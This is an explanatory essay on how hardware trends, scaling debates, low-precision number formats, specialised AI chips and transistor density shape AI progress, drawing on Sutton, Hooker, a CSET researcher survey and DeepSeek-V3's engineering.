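Sutton's examples come from four fields. In chess, a program based on massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people play. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Early vision programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed image features, and neural networks replaced them all.

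He chose these examples after the winners were known, and he includes no computation-heavy method that failed. The vision example also fits his argument less neatly than the others. Krizhevsky and colleagues thought their model needed "lots of prior knowledge to compensate for all the data we don't have". They supplied some of it through convolution, which applies the same small filter everywhere in an image. This builds in the assumptions that a pattern looks much the same wherever it appears and that nearby pixels are the most closely related.

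Sutton mentions that modern networks keep convolution, so he is claiming only that less built-in knowledge works better, not that networks should have none. Later developments mostly support him. The vision transformer, which has even less built-in knowledge of images, does badly at very small scale, but very large versions have been among the most accurate models on ImageNet.

The harder problem for Sutton's advice is that it depends on computation continuing to get cheaper. He acknowledges that if computing power were constant, building in human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. By his own argument, then, such knowledge would become more valuable if computation stopped getting cheaper. This has not yet been tested, because rising budgets have kept training compute growing. Most of the recent growth came from using more chips for longer, so researchers who followed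 Sutton's advice have been relying on rising spending as much as on improving hardware.

### Working around the chips that exist

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) explains why machine-learning researchers stopped thinking about hardware. For decades, general-purpose processors improved so predictably that a specialised chip could lose its advantage within a generation. Developing a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years, and chip companies kept their designs secret. Researchers could not influence any of this, so they "rationally began to treat hardware as a sunk cost".

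Sara Hooker, then at Google, thinks this had a downside. She says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting a network's values to reduce its errors, in the 1960s and rediscovered it twice. LeCun and colleagues combined it with convolution in 1989. But deep networks, which have many layers, took about three decades to win wide acceptance. Hooker largely attributes the delay to the CPU, which suits neural networks poorly because it handles instructions one after another and spends much of its time moving data to and from memory.

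Engineers built parallel computers for AI in the 1980s, but most of those machines suited programs based on logic rather than neural networks. Researchers later found suitable hardware in GPUs, which were developed for video games. In 2012, a group at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a neural network that recognised cats. A year later, other researchers solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

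A modern GPU would have made work much easier for researchers in 1989, but they would still have lacked the later methods that Karpathy tested and millions of labelled images. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that collecting that many had only recently become possible when they built AlexNet.

Hooker's example from current computer vision is the capsule network. Its inventors wanted it to handle rotated objects and the spatial relationships between an object's parts, which ordinary convolutional networks handle badly. Hooker discusses a 2019 paper in which Barham and Isard found that capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because their unusual operations are poorly suited to chips designed to multiply large blocks of numbers.

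Capsule networks may simply not be very good, and Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. But her evidence shows that trying an unusual design takes more resources, which gives researchers a reason to avoid it even if it is promising.

When each new processor ran every program faster, a researcher with an unusual idea could wait for a better computer. With the end of Moore's law, Hooker writes, "we are not guaranteed more compute, hardware will have to earn it". Chip companies now gain speed by specialising their chips, but a specialised chip makes money only if people use it for the same purpose for at least three years, so companies design for methods that are already popular. Slower growth in transistor density could therefore change which methods researchers study, even if rising budgets kept AI as a whole from slowing down.

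Chipmakers eventually respond to research. In 2020 Hooker expected new chips to support pruning, which removes unneeded connections from a network, and the first were already on sale. Nvidia's support for sparsity is one example.

### Preparing for the end of scaling

Other researchers expect the returns from more computation to run out and want the field to prepare. Hooker makes part of this case in *The Hardware Lottery*, arguing that programmers neglected efficiency while faster chips made up for it, so many easy savings remain.

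She also thinks that larger networks already bring too little improvement. Inception V4, an image classifier, has almost twice as many parameters as Inception V3 (41.1 million versus 21.8 million), but its accuracy on ImageNet is 80%, compared with 78.8% for V3.

The error fell from 21.2% to 20%. The ninth-power rule found by Thompson and colleagues predicts a fall to about 19.8%, if computation grew in proportion to the number of adjustable values. Returns were therefore probably this poor all along, rather than having collapsed. Vision kept improving because researchers increased computation by factors of hundreds or thousands, whereas a doubling reduces the error only slightly.

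In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) revisits an old dispute among computer scientists over whether bigger is always better. Compute thresholds are rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. They make sense if computation is a good guide to what a model can do, so lawmakers who adopt them are taking a side in that dispute.

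In her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker goes further and argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing quickly. Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion adjustable values, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many values. In the blog post *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, the investor Dubach (2026) adds that Hooker found the same trend across two years of entries on a public leaderboard. He also lists her claim that scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's size, data and computation to its performance, reliably predict only the loss in the first stage of training, not how well the model will do at useful tasks.

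Comparing model sizes gives weaker evidence than it seems to. The computation needed for training also depends on the amount of text, so a model with 8 billion adjustable values needs as much as one with 176 billion if it learns from 22 times as much text. Developers have been training smaller models for longer. When a small new model beats a large old one, it shows that developers now use computation better, but not that they need less of it to build the best model. Developers also distil some small models from larger ones, which take computation to train too.

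Companies that build the largest models haven't acted on Hooker's conclusion. Dubach notes that her essay appeared as cloud companies were committing another $500 billion to GPU infrastructure, and writes that she could turn out to be "very publicly wrong". The companies' spending reflects what they expect but doesn't prove them right.

Ilya Sutskever, one of the three people who had recommended waiting for faster GPUs in 2012, later told Reuters that "the 2010s were the age of scaling" and that an age of discovery had returned. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Ströbl (2024) quote him as a sign of how opinion had changed, but they call it premature to declare model scaling dead. They also describe inference scaling, which many people expected to replace it. Inference scaling uses more computation each time someone uses a model, for example by letting the model reason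 at length before it answers.

Inference scaling still depends on hardware. If a model does ten times as much computation per answer, its owner pays ten times as much for each answer, so chips that do more work per dollar or per joule would be just as useful as before.

The gains also require steep increases in computation. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* discusses a chart in which OpenAI's o1 solves more competition math problems as computation rises, both in training and in use. Accuracy rises smoothly, but the chart shows computation on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step in accuracy takes several times as much computation as the one before. According to the essay, scaling has nonetheless worked and produced very impressive gains.

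Efficiency is worth pursuing whichever side is right about scaling. A laboratory that halves the computation needed for a model can save money or train a bigger model, and the leading laboratories have mostly trained bigger models. The argument over scaling matters more for how a field should divide its effort. Researchers who gave up on large models too early would fall behind those who didn't, but waiting too long would leave them with few other ideas ready.

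### What researchers say about their own work

Sutton and Hooker disagree even about what their colleagues believe. Sutton complained in 2019 that the field still hadn't learned to rely on computation. In the 2025 lecture *The changing space of optimization*, Hooker describes a belief, held for most of the last two decades, that most progress comes from scaling.

The best evidence on this is a survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the institute that published Lohn and Musser's forecast. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) ran the survey mainly in June and July 2022 and report it in *Resource Democratization*. They had email addresses for 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, and for 3,894 AI workers in industry. Less than 2% of the people on the list responded, giving 410 complete and 123 partial responses.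 About two thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities. Computer vision was the most common specific field, with 151 respondents, but the main results combine all fields.

Ninety percent of respondents rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important to the success of the project from the past five years that had made the "most significant contribution" to their field. Only 52% said the same of "large amounts of compute", and 51% of "unique data".

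If the budget of their current or latest project doubled, about half of the researchers (52%) said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would first buy more or better computing power, and a similar share would first collect or clean data.

The researchers had rejected or abandoned projects in the previous two years more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of computing power. Even so, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little computing power, while 43% had never rejected one for that reason. For many researchers, a shortage of computing power seems to make projects smaller more often than it prevents them.

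The answers about AI as a whole were different. The table shows the share of respondents who strongly agreed that each factor had driven progress over the past decade or would drive it over the next.

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |
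| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Computing power fell from first place to fourth, and algorithms rose from last to first. These were the only two statistically significant changes.

Because respondents rated each factor separately, the figures don't show which one they considered the main cause. The first column adds up to 202%, so the average respondent strongly agreed with about two of the five factors. Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race*, a law firm's summary, therefore overstates the finding by reporting that 59% thought computing power had primarily driven progress.

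The fall from 59% to 40% is also ambiguous, because it may not reflect pessimism about hardware. A researcher who expects chips to stop improving would give computing power a lower rating for the next decade, but so would one who expects chips to keep improving and algorithms to improve even faster.

Researchers who invent algorithms for a living may also favour the flattering explanation that talent and algorithms matter most. Gilbert + Tobin note that CSET itself warned of self-interest in the answers.

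### Who notices a shortage of computing power

CSET found that the researchers who already used the most computing power worried the most about having too little of it, and were more likely to make it their top priority for extra money. They may have chosen fields that need a lot of computing power, or learned from experience how much it helps. They also have a motive to ask for more.

Academic and industrial researchers were about equally concerned, and they reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive projects. But the amount of computation in a GPU-hour can vary widely. In Khandelwal and colleagues' timings, an H100 did more than six times as much work per hour as a desktop GPU. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may use slower chips. They prefer GPU-hours to dollars partly because more people could report them, and partly because a university group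 that owns its machines may report spending nothing.

Researchers adapt to limited computing power so thoroughly that they may stop noticing the limit. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Another said that reviewers often reject papers for having too few experiments when the researchers lacked the computing power to run more. The survey reached mostly people who had published at leading conferences and journals, so it probably missed some people who couldn't publish there because they lacked computing power. CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the project's public archive, shows that adding 47 responses collected through personal networks doesn't change the core results, but adding them does little to make up for the absence of people who never published.

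We also can't learn much about a trend in computing power from a survey about access to it. Suppose a researcher replaces her GPUs every five years, and each time the same money buys 5.5 times as much speed, as it recently did for 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia GPUs. She plans bigger projects after each purchase and never runs short. She would truthfully answer that computing power doesn't limit her, even though its growth makes the bigger projects possible. If price-performance stopped improving, she might not notice until her next purchase.

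Researchers also depend on computing power that other people use. A small group can adapt a distilled version of DINOv3 to medical images on a single GPU, but only because Meta's researchers first trained the full-size model. The group might say it needs more labelled images and another doctoral student, and it would probably be right. The survey counts every respondent equally, although a few projects supply models to thousands of others.

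Musser (2023), the lead author of CSET's report on the survey, argued in The Hill that policy should respond to the whole field, not just to "a few important but anomalous language models". This is good advice for a government that wants to help most researchers, since more GPUs wouldn't solve their main problems. It is less useful for predicting how fast AI will improve, because the anomalous models account for much of the progress.

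### Asking about a history that never happened

Gelles and colleagues describe several other surveys that used hypothetical questions, which come closer to the argument about Moore's law. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee reported in 2019 that most of the experts they surveyed expected unlimited computing power to increase progress by at least 50%. The researchers didn't ask a comparable question about data or talent, so the answers don't show whether computing power matters more than either. When Müller and Bostrom asked in 2016 what would contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, respondents ranked some algorithmic approaches first, followed by computing hardware and then data.

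In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI experts, took the more useful approach of asking about the past. It asked how today's AI would differ if the supply of computing power, data, researchers, funding or better algorithms had been different. Respondents had to guess how the rest of the field would have reacted to changes that never happened.

The answer depends on those guesses. Suppose the computation a dollar buys had doubled every four years instead of every two, with spending flat in both cases. If algorithms halve the computation needed every nine months, effective compute in computer vision would have doubled 1.58 times a year instead of 1.83, making progress 14% slower. If algorithms take 25 months to halve it, progress would have been 26% slower.

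Respondents should give a lower figure than either if they think companies would have spent more to make up for expensive chips, and a higher one if they think researchers needed cheap computation to find the better algorithms. Researchers have little direct evidence from their own work about which view is right, because chips kept improving throughout the careers of nearly all of them.

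## What researchers can do to change hardware trends

AI researchers can get more computation per dollar and per joule, mostly by using numbers with fewer bits and by helping to design chips around their programs. But most of these gains can be made only once. Researchers have almost no direct influence on transistor density, which depends on a few manufacturers and their suppliers. Spending by AI companies has so far increased the amount of silicon produced rather than its transistor density.

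In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) separate the "Bottom" of computing (semiconductor physics and manufacturing) from the "Top" (software, algorithms and hardware design). They argue that silicon transistors can't get much smaller, so the Top is the most promising source of further speedups. Researchers also have the most influence there, because they can rewrite programs themselves, while only a handful of companies can develop a new process node.

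### Faster code on the same chip

Leiserson and colleagues illustrate the point by multiplying two large matrices (grids of numbers), an operation that takes up most of a neural network's time. Course slides from FastCode (2024), an organisation that teaches programmers to write fast code, give a detailed version of this example. Each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, so the program does 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, multiplications and additions. Each row of the table shows a different version of the program on the same computer.

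| Version of the program | Seconds | Gain over the previous version | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8× | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1× | 0.014% |
| Reordered loops | 178 | 6.5× | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation | 55 | 3.3× | 0.3% |
| Parallel loops | 3.0 | 18× | 5.4% |
| Matrices split into blocks | 1.3 | 1.4× | 12.6% |
| Automatic vector instructions | 0.70 | 1.9× | 23.5% |
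| Hand-picked vector instructions | 0.39 | 1.8× | 41.7% |

Python interprets the program while it runs, whereas a C compiler translates it into the processor's instructions beforehand. Reordering the loops leaves the arithmetic unchanged but makes the program read numbers in the order they are stored in memory, so the processor waits less. The later versions divide the work among the processor's cores, split the matrices into blocks small enough to fit in fast memory, and use vector instructions, which each handle several numbers at once.

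The last version is about 53,000 times as fast as the first. Computers that doubled in speed every two years would need 31 years to provide the same gain. But some of this gain comes from using hardware that Moore's law had already supplied. The parallel loops and vector instructions, which together contribute a factor of 59, work only because the processor has many cores and wide arithmetic circuits. Designers could add those because they had transistors to spare.

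The gain also can't be repeated. The optimized code already runs at 41.7% of peak speed, so even perfect code would be only 2.4 times as fast. Most AI researchers already have the whole gain without noticing. Intel's ready-made library does the same multiplication in 0.41 seconds, and researchers who write in Python normally call a library like this one instead of starting with the code at the top of the table.

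Larger gains remain in operations that fewer people have worked on, as FlashAttention showed for language models. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson and colleagues call such improvements "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic". They add in their summary of the paper in *Science* that returns will diminish as people explore each computation more thoroughly.

Large training runs have less room to improve than a naive Python program. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that their training code reached 43.7% of its GPUs' peak 16-bit speed. Perfect code could have run at most 2.3 times as fast by that measure. The limit is somewhat higher if one accounts for the model's use of 8-bit arithmetic, which has a higher peak speed.

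Researchers can change a hardware trend by using fewer bits for each number. Strictly speaking, faster code doesn't change the trend, because the chip can do no more than it could before.

### Numbers with fewer bits

A chip stores a decimal number in three parts: a sign, an exponent that gives the number's rough size, and a fraction that gives its digits. More exponent bits allow a wider range of sizes, and more fraction bits allow finer steps. Dean (2019) explains in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* that multiplying two numbers with M fraction bits takes an array of (M + 1)² small adding circuits, so dropping fraction bits saves a lot of circuitry. A 32-bit number has 23 fraction bits, so the array has 24² = 576 of these circuits.

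The table applies this formula to the main formats. The last column gives the memory needed for the 671 billion adjustable values of DeepSeek-V3.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Adders | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 8 | 23 | 576 | 2,684 GB |
| Standard 16-bit | 5 | 10 | 121 | 1,342 GB |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 64 | 1,342 GB |
| 8-bit (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 16 | 671 GB |
| 4-bit (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 336 GB |

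Researchers helped bring about the first of these reductions. Google's engineers devised bfloat16 to compress the numbers their machines exchanged while training a network together. It keeps the full range of a 32-bit number but gives up precision, which suits neural networks because range matters more than precision in training them. Google then built its second TPU around the format, and in 2018 Intel announced that future processors would support it too.

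Halving the number of bits in each number doubles how many numbers fit in memory and how many a connection can carry each second. It usually also doubles the chip's peak speed. Multipliers shrink by more than half, but the circuits that add up their results and move data shrink less.

Formats with fewer bits are less precise. Between 1 and 2, bfloat16 has 128 evenly spaced values, the 8-bit format has eight, and the 4-bit format has only 1 and 1.5. Zhao and colleagues made 8-bit training work by giving each group of 128 intermediate results, and each 128 × 128 block of the network's adjustable values, its own scaling factor, which stretches or shrinks the numbers to fit the format. An unusually large number then reduces precision in its own group or block instead of a whole layer. They also added up the products of 8-bit numbers at higher precision and kept some parts of the network in 16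 bits.

DeepSeek's researchers tested the method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion adjustable values before using it on DeepSeek-V3. It used half the memory of 16-bit training, and the loss of accuracy was below 0.25%.

Training in 4 bits is newer. Nvidia reported in 2025 that it had trained a language model with 12 billion parameters mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, keeping the most sensitive layers at higher precision. The model scored 62.58% on a hard test of knowledge, and a version trained in 8 bits scored 62.62%. Nvidia sells the chips that do 4-bit arithmetic, so a similar result from an independent group would be stronger evidence, especially with a much larger model.

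According to Dally, smaller number formats contributed the most to making Nvidia's chips a thousand times faster. That source of improvement has nearly run out, because only two halvings remain after 4 bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256, a 4-bit number 16, a 2-bit number four, and a single bit two.

Researchers can also invent a format that no chip supports, but then they may not be able to use it. Zhao and colleagues tried one called LogFMT for the numbers that GPUs send each other. It takes the logarithm of each number in a group of 128, finds the smallest and largest, and divides the distance between them into equal steps:

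step = (max − min) / (2^(n−1) − 2),

where n is the number of bits. With 8 bits there are 126 steps, and they always cover exactly the range that the group needs. In tests on models with about 7 billion adjustable values, 8-bit LogFMT gave better training accuracy than the usual 8-bit formats. But Nvidia's GPUs calculate logarithms and exponentials too slowly, and converting the numbers could add 50 to 100% to the cost of sending them. The group gave the format up and asked chipmakers to build the conversion into future hardware.

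### Chips built around AI programs

Google started designing its own chips because of a rough calculation of how many computers speech recognition would need. Its researchers had trained a neural network that recognized speech much better than the existing system. Dean recalls that if people used the new system as much as seemed plausible, running it on CPUs would have required doubling the number of computers in Google's data centers.

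Neural networks suit a specialised chip because they tolerate imprecise numbers and use only a few kinds of operation. They also don't need much of the circuitry that makes a CPU fast at varied programs, such as the circuits that predict which instruction comes next. The first TPU, which only ran trained networks, left that circuitry out. It had 65,536 circuits that each multiplied two 8-bit numbers and added the result to a running total. Together they did 92 trillion operations per second.

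On average, Google's first TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPUs and GPUs of its time and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per joule. At Moore's pace, a speedup of that size takes eight to ten years. Higher transistor density didn't cause the speedup, because Google made the chip on a 28-nanometre process, no newer than the competing GPU's. The same approach works for small devices. Google's Edge TPU does 4 trillion operations per second on 2 watts, which is as efficient as the vision chip in the earlier 5-watt camera example.

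But a designer can remove a CPU's unneeded machinery only once. Later versions of the TPU gained speed in other ways, including fast connections that let 1,024 TPUs work on the same training run.

AI researchers influence the design of a chip for neural networks mainly by telling its designers what programs it will have to run. Designing, making and installing a chip takes 18 to 24 months, according to Dean. The chip must then be used for long enough to pay for itself, so its designers need to know what neural networks will look like two to five years ahead. Google brings chip designers together with software engineers and AI researchers to discuss this. Such discussions are easier inside one company than between a university laboratory and a chipmaker that keeps its plans secret. Koomey similarly argues that computing in general can still gain from improvements at the Top and from smaller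 switches, but that capturing these gains will require changes in organisation and business models as well as technology.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 GPUs. The H800 is a version of the H100 made worse by export rules, with connections between the GPUs in a machine that run at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Zhao and colleagues fitted the model to this hardware. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, which means it sends each piece of text to only some of its specialised parts, in this case eight of 256 experts spread over eight machines. In the worst case, each piece would have to travel to all eight machines over the slow network between them. The group limited the chosen experts to at most four machines, which halves the worst-case traffic. Inside each machine, the faster connections pass the text on to the right GPUs.

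DeepSeek's researchers also designed DeepSeek-V3 to cope with a shortage of memory. They estimate that language models' need for memory grows by more than 1,000% a year, while the capacity of fast memory grows by less than 50%. A language model stores data about everything it has read so far in a conversation. DeepSeek-V3 compresses these data to 70 kilobytes per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 516 kilobytes for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 52.

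Zhao and colleagues also recommend many changes to chipmakers. They want Nvidia's chips to add up 8-bit products more precisely and to apply the scaling factors in hardware. They also want a separate circuit to handle communication, which occupied up to 20 of the H800's 132 processing units during training. For future accelerators, they recommend stacking memory directly on the processor.

The recommendation with the largest potential effect concerns the connections between chips. Suppose that each GPU holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts (eight specialised ones and one that handles every token), contains about 7,000 numbers, and takes up 1 byte per number on the way out and 2 on the way back. At 50 gigabytes per second, the transfer takes

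3 × 32 × 9 × 7,000 / (50 × 10⁹) ≈ 121 microseconds.

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and each takes twice this long because the GPU alternates between two batches. A user therefore gets at most one token every 14.8 milliseconds, or about 67 per second. At 900 gigabytes per second, the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues stress that these speeds are theoretical, and long conversations would be slower. Still, the limit rises 18-fold without any increase in transistor density, which shows how much the rest of the computer matters.

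It is hard to tell whether such recommendations change anything. Nvidia's Blackwell chips already apply scaling factors to groups of numbers, but Nvidia announced them more than a year before the paper came out. A chipmaker is more likely to listen to a customer that buys hundreds of thousands of chips than to one that regulations limit to a couple of thousand.

The largest AI companies can go further and commission their own chips. Amazon has Trainium, Microsoft has Maia and Meta has MTIA. In October 2025 OpenAI announced it would design accelerators with the chip company Broadcom and start installing them in the second half of 2026. These companies can choose number formats, memory and connections to suit their own models, but transistor density depends on TSMC, which makes their chips as well as Google's and Nvidia's.

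### AI systems as chip designers

AI could also help to design the hardware it runs on. Chip designers have to decide where each block of circuits goes and how the wires run between them. According to Dean, large teams of experts refine this layout step by step, which takes so long that they can't try a radically different one without delaying the chip. He compares the problem to Go, in that a program places one block after another and is scored on the finished layout's area, wire length and signal speed.

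Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in Nature in 2021 that a program of this kind, later named AlphaChip, produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts. Google has used it for several generations of its TPU chips. But when Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested Google's public code in 2023, older automatic methods often did as well or better. One of these was simulated annealing, which makes random changes and keeps mostly the helpful ones.

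Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in 2024 that the test was unfair because the critics hadn't first trained the program on other chips, although learning from earlier layouts is its main advantage. The critics had also used much less computing power, stopped training too early and tested it on older kinds of chip. These are serious objections, and Google's continued use of AlphaChip suggests that its engineers find it helpful. But the TPU layouts are confidential, so outsiders can't check how much better AlphaChip did on them than a good conventional program would have.

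Better chip layouts make little difference to the future of Moore's law. They shorten wires and waste less space, but they don't make transistors smaller. If wires use half of a chip's energy, a layout that makes them 6% shorter cuts the chip's energy use by 3%. Later layouts can improve on this only until the wires are as short as possible.

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind presented in 2025, proposes changes to a program, tests them and builds on the best ones. It proposed removing unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies matrices, and Google's engineers included the change in a future TPU. Google DeepMind acknowledged that other design software would have caught them later. AlphaEvolve also improved software, making an important operation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1%.

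Automatic design might help more by saving time. If every new chip arrived six months earlier, and price-performance kept improving by 30% a year, a dollar would buy 14% more computation at any given date, though the yearly improvement would still be 30%.

### Can AI money buy density?

AI researchers affect chip manufacturing only through what their employers order and how much those employers pay. They don't decide when TSMC introduces a new node or which machines it buys.

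Expectations once helped to keep transistor density growing, because companies planned around Moore's forecast. A new node needs lithography machines, chemicals, wafers and design software from many companies, and each of these takes years to develop. A supplier that finishes late delays everyone else, while one that finishes early has no customers yet. The industry's shared roadmap listed what chipmakers would need in each future year, including needs that had no known solution, so suppliers could aim for the same date. Every chipmaker also had to assume that its rivals would meet that date.

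Expectations alone weren't enough, though, as the failed forecasts of 30-gigahertz processors show. Each doubling also took more work than the last. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They found that doubling chip density required more than 18 times as many researchers as it had about 45 years earlier, in the early 1970s. That is an increase of 6.6% a year, so each two-year doubling required about 14% more researchers than the one before.

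Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the research, calls it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 33 million times as dense, so the next doubling adds about 33 million times as much density as the first. Even if that doubling takes 18 times as many researchers, each of them adds almost two million times as much density as a researcher did in the first.

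That is a fair objection to the idea that chip engineers have become unproductive. But it doesn't change the outlook for AI much, because AI's progress depends on doublings of effective compute, as the ninth-power rule for image recognition showed.

The AI industry could probably afford to restore the pace of Moore's law. TSMC's plans imply that transistor density will take about ten years to double, five times as long as under Moore's law. If progress is proportional to research effort, returning to two years would take five times the present effort, and that effort would then have to keep growing. TSMC spent about $6.4 billion on research and development in 2024. Five times that would be $32 billion a year, or about 3% of the $1 trillion that Epoch AI expects companies to invest in AI in 2026. This figure doesn't include the extra money that equipment makers would need.

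The assumption behind this figure is optimistic, because five times as many engineers would duplicate some of each other's work, and some steps take years however many people work on them. Density growth has also slowed far more than it would have if each doubling were 14% harder than the last, so the next improvements are probably harder than the historical trend implies.

AI companies also have little reason to fund denser transistors, which would arrive years from now and which TSMC would sell to their rivals as well. A company that buys more of today's chips gets the extra computing power sooner and doesn't have to share it. TSMC has responded to this demand with ever larger packages, while its planned density gains through 2029 remain small.

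More money would most plausibly buy High-NA lithography machines, which TSMC considers too expensive for now. They can print lines 40% narrower, which would allow 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times the density if everything on the chip shrank that much in both directions. Memory cells and wires would shrink less, so the real gain would be smaller. If AI companies paid enough for their chips, TSMC might buy the machines sooner. Like stacked transistors, the machines would provide one large increase in density, not a new series of doublings.

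### Who holds each lever

The methods researchers can use themselves bring gains quickly, but those gains soon run out. A few manufacturers control transistor shrinking, which brought repeated gains for half a century.

| Lever | Who holds it | Time to take effect | Can the gain be repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster code | Any good programmer | Days to months | Not for the same operation, once it nears peak speed |
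| Fewer bits per number | Researchers who test formats and chipmakers who support them | Months if chips support the format, years if not | Two more halvings after 4 bits |
| Chips designed for AI | Chip designers and the largest AI companies | 18 to 24 months per chip | One large gain, then smaller ones |
| Better layouts | Chip designers | One generation of chips | Small gains, up to a limit |
| Denser transistors | TSMC, Intel, a few other manufacturers and their suppliers | Several years | Yes in the past, but with rising effort |

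A one-time gain can still be valuable. If a laboratory doubles its training speed by moving from 8 bits to 4, and also raises utilisation from 40% to 60%, the same chips do three times as much useful work. Price-performance that improves by 30% a year takes 4.2 years to triple.

Reaching 1-bit precision and 100% utilisation would make training 20 times as fast, which is equal to about 11 years of the price-performance trend, but neither looks achievable. If price-performance stopped improving, researchers would need to find another twofold gain every 2.6 years to replace the trend.
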